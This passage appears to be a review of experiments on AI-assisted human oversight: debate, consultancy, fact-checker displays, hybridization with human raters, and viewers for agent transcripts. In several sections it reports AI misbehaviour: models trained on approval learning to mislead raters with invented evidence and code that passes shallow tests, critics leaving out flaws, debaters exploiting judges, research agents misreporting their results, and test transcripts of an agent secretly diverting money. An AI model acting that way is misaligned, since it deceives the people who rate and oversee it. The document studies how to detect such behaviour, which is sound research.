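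Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the other half, but the planned test showed no significant benefit. In an exploratory analysis, they did better than the other half when the model's direct answer was wrong. The arguments may mainly have made people less ready to follow the model, because those who read them moved less toward its answer overall. The difference between how far they moved toward right answers and toward wrong ones was not measurably larger. However, the researchers saw no loss of accuracy on questions the model answered correctly, so there may still have been a real improvement. Promising some participants a £6 bonus for a good questioning strategy made no detectable difference.

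### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

The participants in that experiment couldn't look anything up. For a second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, paid them at least $840 each, and gave them 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes searching the web without AI and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and participants again knew it was usually but not always right.

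Half of the participants also received six research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer. They were 73% accurate, and the others were 74%. In the first of two waves of recruitment, the people with the research questions did slightly but significantly worse than the others. That difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants earned $15 for each right answer, but that wave was also smaller.

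People were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching the web, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so searching helped people somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase for wrong answers to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes.

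A search that finds nothing wrong can reasonably make someone more confident. Suppose people start out 75% sure, and a search turns up contrary evidence for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Their confidence should rise to about 80% if they find no such evidence and fall to about 33% if they find some. Their average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 66%. The increase in the study suggests that people gave too much weight to finding nothing, or missed contrary evidence when they saw it. People who began with too little trust in GPT-4 might also show such an increase.

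In the conference version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), one participant who found nothing that contradicted a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." The suggested research questions also gave little help. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

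Ten more people researched the same 48 questions without seeing any AI answers, and averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The two high scores show that a non-expert could find most of the answers online. But the group was too small to establish that GPT-4's answers held good researchers back, and its members were not randomly assigned.

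### Debates about a hidden text

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. Researchers often compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is right half the time, so a judge who always believes the expert scores 50%.

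The first tests with people used human debaters. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who had read a long passage to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about it. The arguments did not make judges who hadn't read the full passage more accurate, but selected extracts from the passage did. A follow-up that added counterarguments found no benefit from them either.

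Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023), judges could not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. Judges were 84% accurate with debates and 74% with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) also hid the story from judges, but used language models as debaters. Human judges were 88% accurate, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

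Much of the improvement from 60% to 88% may come from learning what the story says. Consultancy is a fairer comparison because the consultant could also quote from the story, and debate still scored 10 points higher. In a debate, the opponent can answer a misleading quotation with a better one, which nobody does in consultancy.

But consultancy is an easy method to beat, because it makes the model argue for a wrong answer half the time, which a model in real use wouldn't do. Under *open consultancy*, a model argues for the answer it would normally give, as GPT-4 did in Recchia's second study. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

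### Newer tests of debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates in which the debaters had no text to quote that was hidden from the judge. The 507 participants judged claims about technologies such as supersonic aircraft. One group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 of 92 judges, p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

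That comparison is weaker evidence than the increase suggests. The debate group started below 50%, so even random changes of answer would have raised its accuracy. Its final score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it can't be distinguished from guessing. The difference between the two groups' final scores could also easily be due to chance (p is about 0.25). The result from a larger pool of people, including those who went on to discuss the debates in groups, is more convincing, with 61.3% accuracy. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

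Judges were more accurate when they were highly confident. In the pool, 75% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct, but only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident. An organization could accept those verdicts and send the rest for further checking.

Debates can also reward good rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories they had not read. They rewrote one side's arguments to exploit the judges' biases, for example by adding jargon or length. This moved verdicts toward that side whether it was right or wrong. Although the opponent could reply, its speeches stayed the same after the rewrite, so a debater who could point out the tricks might do better.

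Other recent work has studied AI judges that replace human ones. Carro and colleagues found that debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes a study by Engels and colleagues in which debate did best of four oversight games, but success rates in all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

### More help, fewer corrections

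*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of assisted raters, studied help other than critiques and debates. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including possible deception by AI systems and unsafe plans by AI agents. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. Others saw the task split into smaller questions, many of which the model had already answered. The researchers combined three raters' answers on each item.

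| | No aid | Candidate answers | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| When the aiding model's standalone answer was wrong | 36.7% or 36.2% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change when that answer was right | – | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

(The two unaided figures in the second row correspond to the two models, Claude Sonnet for candidate answers and Gemini for smaller questions.)

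Candidate answers led to a gain of 7.3 points when Sonnet was right and a loss of 16.1 points when it was wrong. Sonnet alone was right 65.3% of the time, so the overall change was a loss of about 0.8 points (0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1). A more accurate model could turn that into a gain, but raters would still correct fewer of its mistakes.

The effects also differed by task. Both aids raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions. The assistants' lack of a search tool may have contributed to that drop. Shi and colleagues describe the comparisons as observational, so differences between raters could explain some of the changes.

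Listing candidate answers shows raters alternatives, as a debate does, but it did not reliably protect them from wrong answers. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters seldom picked the right one. On a set of questions about deceptive AI, they did so in only 11% of the cases where they chose a listed answer. The display included no arguments against the wrong candidates, which a critic or an opposing debater would provide.

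### What happens when a model trains on the ratings

In all these experiments, the model stayed the same while people judged it. If developers then use the judgments as rewards, the model changes in response to them. Suppose it is right on a share *p* of questions, and raters approve of a share *H* of right answers and *F* of wrong ones. Its approval rate is

*p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

Training can raise the approval rate by making more answers right or by making wrong answers more convincing. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time (*p*), and raters approve 80% of its right answers (*H*) and 60% of its wrong ones (*F*), so the approval rate is 74%. Raising *p* to 80% would increase approval to 76%, but raising *F* to 70% would increase it to 77%, so the misleading change gets the larger reward.

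An aid that raises *H* and *F* equally doesn't strengthen the reward for being right. An aid that lowers *F* to 40% does strengthen it, because being right 10 points more often now adds 4 points of approval, while making errors 10 points more convincing adds 3. For training, it therefore matters whether an aid helps raters tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes them agree more often.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found evidence that training can make errors more convincing. They trained models with standard methods based on human approval, without instructing them to deceive anyone. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to judge the models' answers to questions about stories and their solutions to programming problems. Training made the models better at convincing people but not at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people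 accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programs.

The trained models sometimes supported wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to run. A rater who relied on such tests would approve more programs after the models were trained, even though the programs were no better.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train models to write solutions to school math problems that are easy to check. A small "verifier" model learned to judge whether solutions were correct. A "helpful" model earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" model earned them for incorrect solutions that fooled it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool.

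As training went on, people with limited time also became more accurate at checking the helpful model's solutions, even though the training used only the small verifier's judgments. But they became less accurate at checking the sneaky model's solutions. The method can therefore produce both answers that are easier to check and a model that is good at hiding mistakes from people. The researchers could reward the helpful model only when it was right because the math problems had known answers. Developers could not do this on a task where nobody knows the answer.

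If raters rely on an AI critic, the model being rated can earn approval with mistakes that the critic doesn't mention. Saunders and colleagues found signs that models leave some flaws they can detect out of their critiques. Rewarding the critic for pleasing raters may also teach it to invent convincing flaws. Training the critic on planted bugs, as McAleese and colleagues did, provides a partial check because someone knows where the bugs are.

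Debate is meant to correct for this by rewarding an opponent who exposes the errors. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of models trained this way. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, models trained through debate exploited the reward less than models given standard training on AI feedback. Neither result shows how well human raters would do. To find out, researchers would need to train a model on ratings from people using an aid, then have people use the same aid to judge the model's new answers to questions with known solutions.

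## Which parts of an AI fact-checker's work should a human rater see?

Critics and debaters give raters a finished argument. A model that checks facts also produces searches, quotations and notes before it reaches a verdict, and a developer can choose which of these to show raters. Raters who see only the evidence, without the verdict, take longer because they have to draw the conclusion themselves, but a wrong verdict can't mislead them.

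### Passages or an explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues compared several of these options in a study of 80 online workers (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 2023). Each worker judged 20 claims that other people had based on Wikipedia and written to fool readers, and half the claims were false.

There were five groups of 16 workers. The first saw only the claims. The second also saw ten paragraphs that a search program found in Wikipedia. The third saw a short explanation in which ChatGPT used the same paragraphs to argue either that the claim was true or that it was false. The fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for both answers, and the fifth saw the paragraphs and the one-sided explanation.

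Workers were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. They took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.53 with the paragraphs. But ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, so workers in both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied every verdict.

The two aids had very different effects when ChatGPT was wrong:

| What workers saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | *c* |
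|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

(For d′ and *c*, workers who saw no verdict count as accepting it if they reached the same answer.)

With groups this small, the margin of error on a difference in d′ is about ±0.5, which is too large to rank the four aids. The aids differed more clearly in the criterion, which is how readily workers agreed with ChatGPT. Workers who read the explanation agreed much more readily than those who read the paragraphs, and when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people with no help. Many wrote that the explanation was convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the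 topic.

Workers who overruled a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial in the Bronx.

Workers who saw both the explanation and the paragraphs took 2.7 minutes per claim, which removed the time saving. They were also less accurate when ChatGPT was wrong than workers who saw only the paragraphs, though that difference could be chance.

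Other experiments from the same period also found that verdicts can harm people's judgment. *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* reports that wrong labels from a language model misled crowd workers. Workers who saw the model's output also tended to overestimate how truthful statements were. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's fact-checks could make people worse at telling true political headlines from false ones.

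### A checker with separable parts

In the Gemini study, Jain and colleagues divided a checker's work into smaller parts. The 1,918 sentences they used came from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, would be "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three specially trained raters judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

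The researchers trained a Gemini model to check a sentence in five steps:

1. It divides the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selects the most useful quotations from the results.
4. It explains, claim by claim, what the quotations show.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and then on the whole sentence.

A program confirmed that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results. No similar check covered the reasoning or the verdict, so raters had the most reason to trust the evidence. The checker's confidence was the share of its repeated runs that agreed, which ranged from 0.5 to 1 because there were only two possible verdicts.

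### Giving the doubtful sentences to people

Taking the majority vote of the people who judged each sentence raised human accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, still below the checker's 87.7%.

But people did better on the sentences that the checker was unsure about. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the checker was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the people's majority vote. This makes it possible to use *hybridization*, which gives each case to either the AI or human raters, usually according to the AI's confidence. For example, the checker's verdict on the Curie sentence would be final if the checker were 95% sure, but people would decide if it were 58% sure.

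Let *r* be the share of cases that go to people, *h* the people's accuracy on those cases and *m* the machine's. The gain over using the machine alone is

*r* × (*h* − *m*)

The 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total, so raising accuracy on them from 60.5% to 71.3% raises overall accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain is statistically significant (p = 0.012). People therefore improved on an AI that was more accurate than they were overall. The typical team in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and her colleagues did not.

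The researchers picked a threshold of 0.62 because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones. The gain doesn't depend on that exact threshold, though, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the checker alone.

### What each part of the display did

The next experiment tested whether seeing the checker's work helped people judge the sentences the checker was unsure about. Seeing it could easily make their judgments worse, because the checker was less accurate than they were on these sentences.

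Jain and colleagues set up ten separate groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection from the checker's output. Every display warned that the information could be misleading.

People without help judged 67.3% of the 280 doubtful sentences correctly. Only one of the nine displays raised that figure significantly. It showed the search results and the selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, and people who saw it were right 73.3% of the time (p = 0.023). A single result of that strength among nine comparisons could still be luck, but the results for the checker's right and wrong verdicts make it more convincing:

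| What raters saw | Accuracy when the checker was right | Accuracy when the checker was wrong | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

(The 45% follows from the third display's overall accuracy of 69.8%.)

Showing raters only the evidence helped when the checker was right (p = 0.009) and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. It raised d′ by about 0.3, more than the margin of error of roughly 0.2, assuming independent judgments. Adding the reasoning and verdicts produced the largest gain when the checker was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. Compared with no help, this barely changed d′. Its main effect was a large shift in the criterion, which made raters readier to agree with a checker that was wrong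 on four in ten of the sentences.

Showing raw search results without the selected quotations neither helped nor hurt raters, so the checker seems to have been useful mainly for finding the right passage. Showing the verdict alone helped when it was right, and the harm when it was wrong just missed statistical significance. With a confidence score added to the verdict, the harm was significant (p = 0.042), even though the checker's scores were fairly well calibrated and were all low on the sentences it got wrong.

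The small debate, with its two opposing cases, also made no measurable difference in either situation. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and raters may have ignored it.

Showing raters the evidence may have been harmless partly because a checker can find good quotations and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. The study sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right and did not assess the quotations separately, so raters could have seen sound evidence on sentences the checker got wrong. If the quotations had been misleading, hiding the verdict would have protected raters less.

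Paying raters for accuracy did not solve the problem of misleading verdicts. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Among people without help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences that the checker got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = 0.049). But with or without the bonus, people who saw the reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse on those sentences than people who didn't. So the people who saw them were probably not following the checker just to save effort.

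### Practice removed the benefit

Jain and colleagues also combined evidence with hybridization, in which people decide some sentences and the checker decides the rest. They collected more ratings with the evidence display, this time from anyone who had taken part before. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences that people decided. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help.

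That comparison gives the evidence too much credit. The ratings without help came from the first round, and by the time of the later round many participants had practiced the task. A third wave of experiments compared practiced raters with and without help, and the advantage almost disappeared:

| | First round, no help | Later round, evidence | Third wave, no help | Third wave, evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
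| Accuracy of hybridization | 89.3% | 91.3% | 90.3% | 90.5% |

By the third wave, individuals working without help were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%. This improvement with practice was slightly larger than the one earlier raters got from seeing evidence. Some of it may have come from better raters being more likely to return, rather than from learning.

The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences to 70.0% (p = 0.004). This makes sense because the checker's verdicts on these sentences were right only 60.5% of the time, so raters who could already reach 74% had little to gain from the verdicts.

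The case for hiding the verdict applies mainly to these doubtful sentences. When the checker was more confident, some displays with verdicts helped raters more than evidence did. But the checker alone was even more accurate on those sentences, so there was no reason to ask people about them. So a developer who tested displays on all 1,918 sentences could choose one that worsens raters' judgments on the sentences they would get under hybridization.

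### Evidence without a verdict in other settings

In *Catch Me if You Search*, an independent test of evidence without a verdict, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of nine chatbot answers on a five-point scale. Three answers were genuine, three contained a minor fabrication and three contained a major one. For a question about swallowing gum, the minor fabrication was that gum often blocks the intestines, and the major one was that it wraps itself around the internal organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

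The researchers randomly assigned people to see no search results, to see the top three results from Google, or to run a search themselves:

| | Genuine answers | Minor fabrications | Major fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Supplied search results and people's own searches both lowered the ratings of false answers without lowering those of genuine ones, so people did not simply become more suspicious of every answer. The rating gap between genuine answers and minor fabrications grew from 0.32 points without search results to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with people's own searches. Only people who searched for themselves rated genuine answers higher than people without search results did. The results they found were no more accurate or relevant than the supplied ones,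 so the act of searching may have made the evidence more persuasive.

However, the improvement was modest. People with search results still rated minor fabrications at about 3.4, above the middle of the scale, even though about nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer. They also had a lower opinion of the chatbot than people who saw no results, which gives its maker a reason not to show the results.

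Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied people who check data that an AI has extracted from documents, a common task in research reviews and legal work. Their 162 participants each judged 15 entries, such as a study's location or main finding, drawn from three news articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the entries were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had three passages that a search program picked, and a third had a language model's explanation of the entry.

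Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the passages and 80.8% with the explanation, differences that could be chance. But combining these figures with how often each group accepted the entries reveals a large difference:

| What participants saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Right entries accepted | Wrong entries accepted | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 |
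| Three passages | 33.0 | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 |

Participants who saw passages or the whole article caught roughly three-quarters or more of the errors, while those who saw explanations caught only about 40%. The three groups were about equally good at telling correct entries from incorrect ones. The effect of explanations was almost entirely to make participants more willing to accept an entry as correct. Overall accuracy did not reveal this because most entries were correct.

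The comparison puts explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. It sometimes objected anyway. A checker allowed to reject answers would probably have misled people less often.

When an entry was a list or a summary, participants who saw passages tended to reject too many right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not contain everything they needed. Participants were most accurate on those entries when they saw the whole article, though its advantage over the passages was not statistically significant.

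### Does hybridization work on other tasks?

Rishub Jain also directed a follow-up with a much wider range of material, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). Its 1,886 items came from nine sources and included questions about long stories, graduate-level science, logic puzzles, factual searches and transcripts of AI systems that might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and three to five people from a pool of 420 also answered it. People could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

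The researchers left out one source because the model had already answered 98.3% of its questions correctly. On the 952 items they kept for testing, the model was right 68.9% of the time, the people's majority vote 49.9%, and the best form of hybridization 69.3%. That 0.4-point gain over the model is about four more right answers, and the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect so small, so it is no evidence that hybridization helped.

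People had less to contribute here than in the Gemini study. They were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. Even so, always siding with whichever was right would have raised accuracy to about 78%. Almost all of that possible gain was lost because the model's confidence did not show which items to give to people.

The problem was worst on the three sets of transcripts about deception. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating the model's confidence, and on these transcripts all of them had an AUC of about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. In one set, the model was confident throughout but right only 59% of the time.

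Better calibration would change the confidence scores without making them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The Gemini checker's confidence was useful because it was lower on the sentences the checker got wrong.

People and the model caught different kinds of deception. In transcripts where an AI tutor had a hidden goal, people noticed social manipulation, such as steering a conversation toward getting someone's email address, while the model was better at noticing suspicious links. Dividing cases between them by type of threat might therefore work better than dividing them by confidence. But the researchers found this pattern by reading a small number of disagreements afterwards, and nobody has tested it on new cases.

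### Two candidate answers

Xu and colleagues also tested whether AI help could make people more useful on the items where the model was least confident. A separate group of 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. On the 122 test items like these, individual accuracy was 38.3% with the two answers and 28.4% without them. The model alone was right on 37.7%.

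Most of the improvement came from items that the model got right:

| | Without help | With two answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (p = 0.006) |
| Model wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (p = 0.213) |

The first row had fewer items but accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain. The benefit also shrank when the researchers combined people's answers, probably because voting had already removed some individual mistakes. The majority vote was right 38.5% of the time with the two answers and 35.2% without them.

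The paper calls this pattern overreliance, and participants did adopt the model's suggestions 61% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 77% when it was right. But they were no less accurate on the model's mistakes than people without help, so this was not overreliance by the measure Jain and colleagues used. The two answers seem to have given people something to follow without much helping them notice when the model was wrong. In the larger study by Shi and colleagues, candidate answers clearly made people less accurate in those cases.

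None of these experiments tested a display that shows evidence without an answer, which had worked best in the Gemini study. For many of the tasks, it isn't obvious what such a display would contain. A quotation can settle a factual claim, but there may be no quotation that shows whether an AI agent is behaving honestly.

### How splitting the task hid the deception

Another approach is to break a question into smaller ones and give people only those the model is less confident about. GPT-5-mini divided each item into about nine subtasks on average, answered them, and flagged those where its confidence was below 0.8. People had to answer the flagged subtasks, about a fifth of the total, and the model then combined everything into a final answer.

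This helped with questions that chained several facts together, such as finding a politician who took office in the year of some other event. People could look up each fact separately. On 20 difficult questions of this kind, the majority answer from people with help was right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for people without help and 30% for the model. With so few questions, the difference is only suggestive.

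On the deception transcripts, the method got all 17 test items wrong, while the majority vote of unaided people got nine right. The model had divided each conversation's topic into subtasks and left out the question to be answered about the conversation. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link while giving gardening advice. The model produced ten subtasks on topics like weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

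Another transcript showed an AI agent secretly moving money to an unauthorized account. The model divided the transcript into 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all of them confidently itself, so the human overseers received no flagged subtasks.

Xu and colleagues suggest either telling the model to ask about the assistant's behavior at each stage or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. Highlighting would let people judge the conversation as a whole, but it would still depend on the model to identify those passages. The model's confidence was least informative for that task on these transcripts.

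## Do charts and viewers for many outputs improve evaluation?

A developer deciding whether to release a new model has to judge its general behavior, not one sentence or conversation. The evidence may be thousands of answers, or the records of an *agent*, a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. A single record, called a *transcript* or *trace*, can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a post by the nonprofit lab Transluce. Nobody can read all of that, so the developer has to choose what to open, find patterns in it and decide what counts as good.

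Reading a handful of outputs misses rare problems. If a model fails on 2% of prompts, there is a 90% chance that five random answers will all look fine (0.98⁵), and a 36% chance that 50 will. Reading only an agent's final product misses other problems. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes research agents that report results their code doesn't produce, or claim to have used methods that their logs show they never ran. An overseer can catch these false claims only by comparing the report with the files and logs.

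### Charts that compare two models

Developers often run a new model and an older one on the same few hundred or few thousand prompts, then have a third model judge which answers are better. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Google staff use to explore the results. The judge rates each pair of answers, A and B, several times on a scale from 1.5 ("A is much better") to −1.5 ("B is much better"). An average above 0.3 counts as a win for A, and one below −0.3 as a win for B.

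The tool lists the prompts with both answers, the score and a summary of the judge's reasons. Charts beside the list show how often each model wins on each type of prompt, which phrases one model uses far more than the other, and which reasons the judge gives most. To make the chart of reasons, a model shortens the reasons to bullet points, and another reads a sample of the bullets and proposes labels such as "Is more concise". Software then assigns each bullet to every label with a similar enough meaning, and counts how often the reasons under each label favored each model.

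The chart omits some of the judge's reasons. Suppose the judge rates a pair six times, choosing A four times (1.0 each) and B twice (−1.0 each). The average is 0.33, a narrow win for A. The tool then summarizes only the four reasons that favored A, so the chart leaves out the two that favored B, although a user can still open the full ratings.

Six Google employees tried the tool on their own recent results while thinking aloud. One hid the judge's scores and guessed them before looking. Another read the new model's worst-scoring answers to check whether the judge was right. A third noticed an unusually high win rate for one type of prompt, traced it to a group of the judge's reasons about conciseness, counted words, and found answers that were far too short. These methods are sensible, but the study didn't compare the tool with another or check whether the participants' conclusions were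 true. Kahng and colleagues also acknowledge that the tool can group reasons incorrectly. It gained over 400 users in three months, which shows that people wanted it.

### Checking the automatic graders

Models that grade other models also make mistakes. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps people choose graders that agree with them. The user accepts or edits suggested criteria, such as "no hashtags". For each criterion, a model writes several checks, some as code and some as instructions for another model. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks. It then reports their *coverage* (the share of bad outputs they reject) and *false failure rate* (the share of good outputs they reject).

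The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses its own criteria. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's checks rejected 73% of the bad ones and SPADE's rejected 49%, while both rejected 39% of the good ones. These rates give a d′ of about 0.89 for EvalGen and 0.25 for SPADE. On 84 medical records, the two systems did equally well, and both missed two-thirds of the bad outputs. The researchers picked EvalGen's criteria themselves, and two of them had graded every output, so an ordinary user might gain less from EvalGen.

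Nine practitioners also used EvalGen to build checks for 100 outputs that listed the people and organizations named in tweets. Their agreement that the checks matched their grades averaged 3.8 on a seven-point scale and ranged from 1 to 6. Many were unsure what they wanted. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided after reading more outputs that only most of the items had to be proper nouns. One of these two also marked some outputs as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

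Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. This makes an evaluation's accuracy hard to measure, because people's standards may change during a session. Several participants wished they had read more outputs before choosing criteria, and one suggested requiring at least 20.

### Laying answers side by side

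Another approach keeps the text in view and marks what the answers share or how they differ. Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, built an interface that can highlight identical passages or the words that most distinguish each answer from the rest. It can also use the same color for sentences that have similar wording and appear at a similar point in different answers. A reader comparing 50 explanations of a light bulb can then quickly see which ones mention the gas inside it.

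In a controlled study, 24 students used both this interface and a plain list. When they chose and edited one of nine draft emails, the interface made no significant difference to how long they took or how satisfied they were with the result. Given ten minutes to list differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4, they listed significantly more with the interface (p < 0.01).

That is better evidence than satisfaction ratings, but the researchers counted the differences students reported without checking that they were real. If a student wrongly concluded that GPT-4 gives more warnings, that would still have counted. Students also worked longer with the interface (9.7 minutes versus 8.8), which may explain part of the gain. In a separate case study, a user looked at 50 answers and found that her prompt had failed once. She planned to use the prompt in a web application, where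 a single bad output could break something else.

*Evalet* (2025) splits each answer into fragments by function, then makes a separate map for each criterion, showing the fragments from many answers. An overseer can see which kinds of fragment recur without comparing whole answers.

### Viewers for agent transcripts

In March 2025, Transluce released Docent, a tool for searching and grouping agent transcripts. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang et al., 2025) says it can reveal broken tasks and unexpected behavior within minutes. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a method with two main steps. First, a model reads each transcript separately and answers a question, such as whether and why the agent tried to open files that don't exist. The second step groups those answers by cause. The user can inspect the plan and the prompts behind it. CAISI, a US government center, reports in *Analyzing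 Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it has used similar AI tools to find cheating in its own tests.

Grouping runs can reveal problems that are not visible in any single run. *Taxi* (2026) describes five cases from systems in real use. In one, an expired login token caused failures across many unrelated runs. The agents often worked around such problems and finished their tasks, so the problem was visible in a cluster of nearly identical login errors but not in the "success" or "failure" label on each run. These cases are examples of what the method found, and they don't include a count of what it missed or a comparison with people who worked without it.

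Other viewers released in 2026 focus on single runs. *Transect* (2026) places an agent's activities, events and token use on one timeline, with links to the original text. *Atlas* (2026) surveys people on which of two interfaces helped them more, for example in understanding what an agent decided and why. In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people used two viewers to search for runs with specified features, such as a command repeated 20 times, and rated the new viewer 8 to 9 out of 10. All five used the viewers in the same order, and according to the paper, the tasks may have favored a visual tool.

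*AgentGUI* (2026) has a stronger design. Eight people answered 14 or 15 factual questions about each of two agent runs, one with the new interface and one with an existing dashboard. The researchers varied the order and recorded time and accuracy. However, a single score of 50% on the dashboard affected the accuracy comparison. Looking up what an agent did is also easier than judging whether it did it well.

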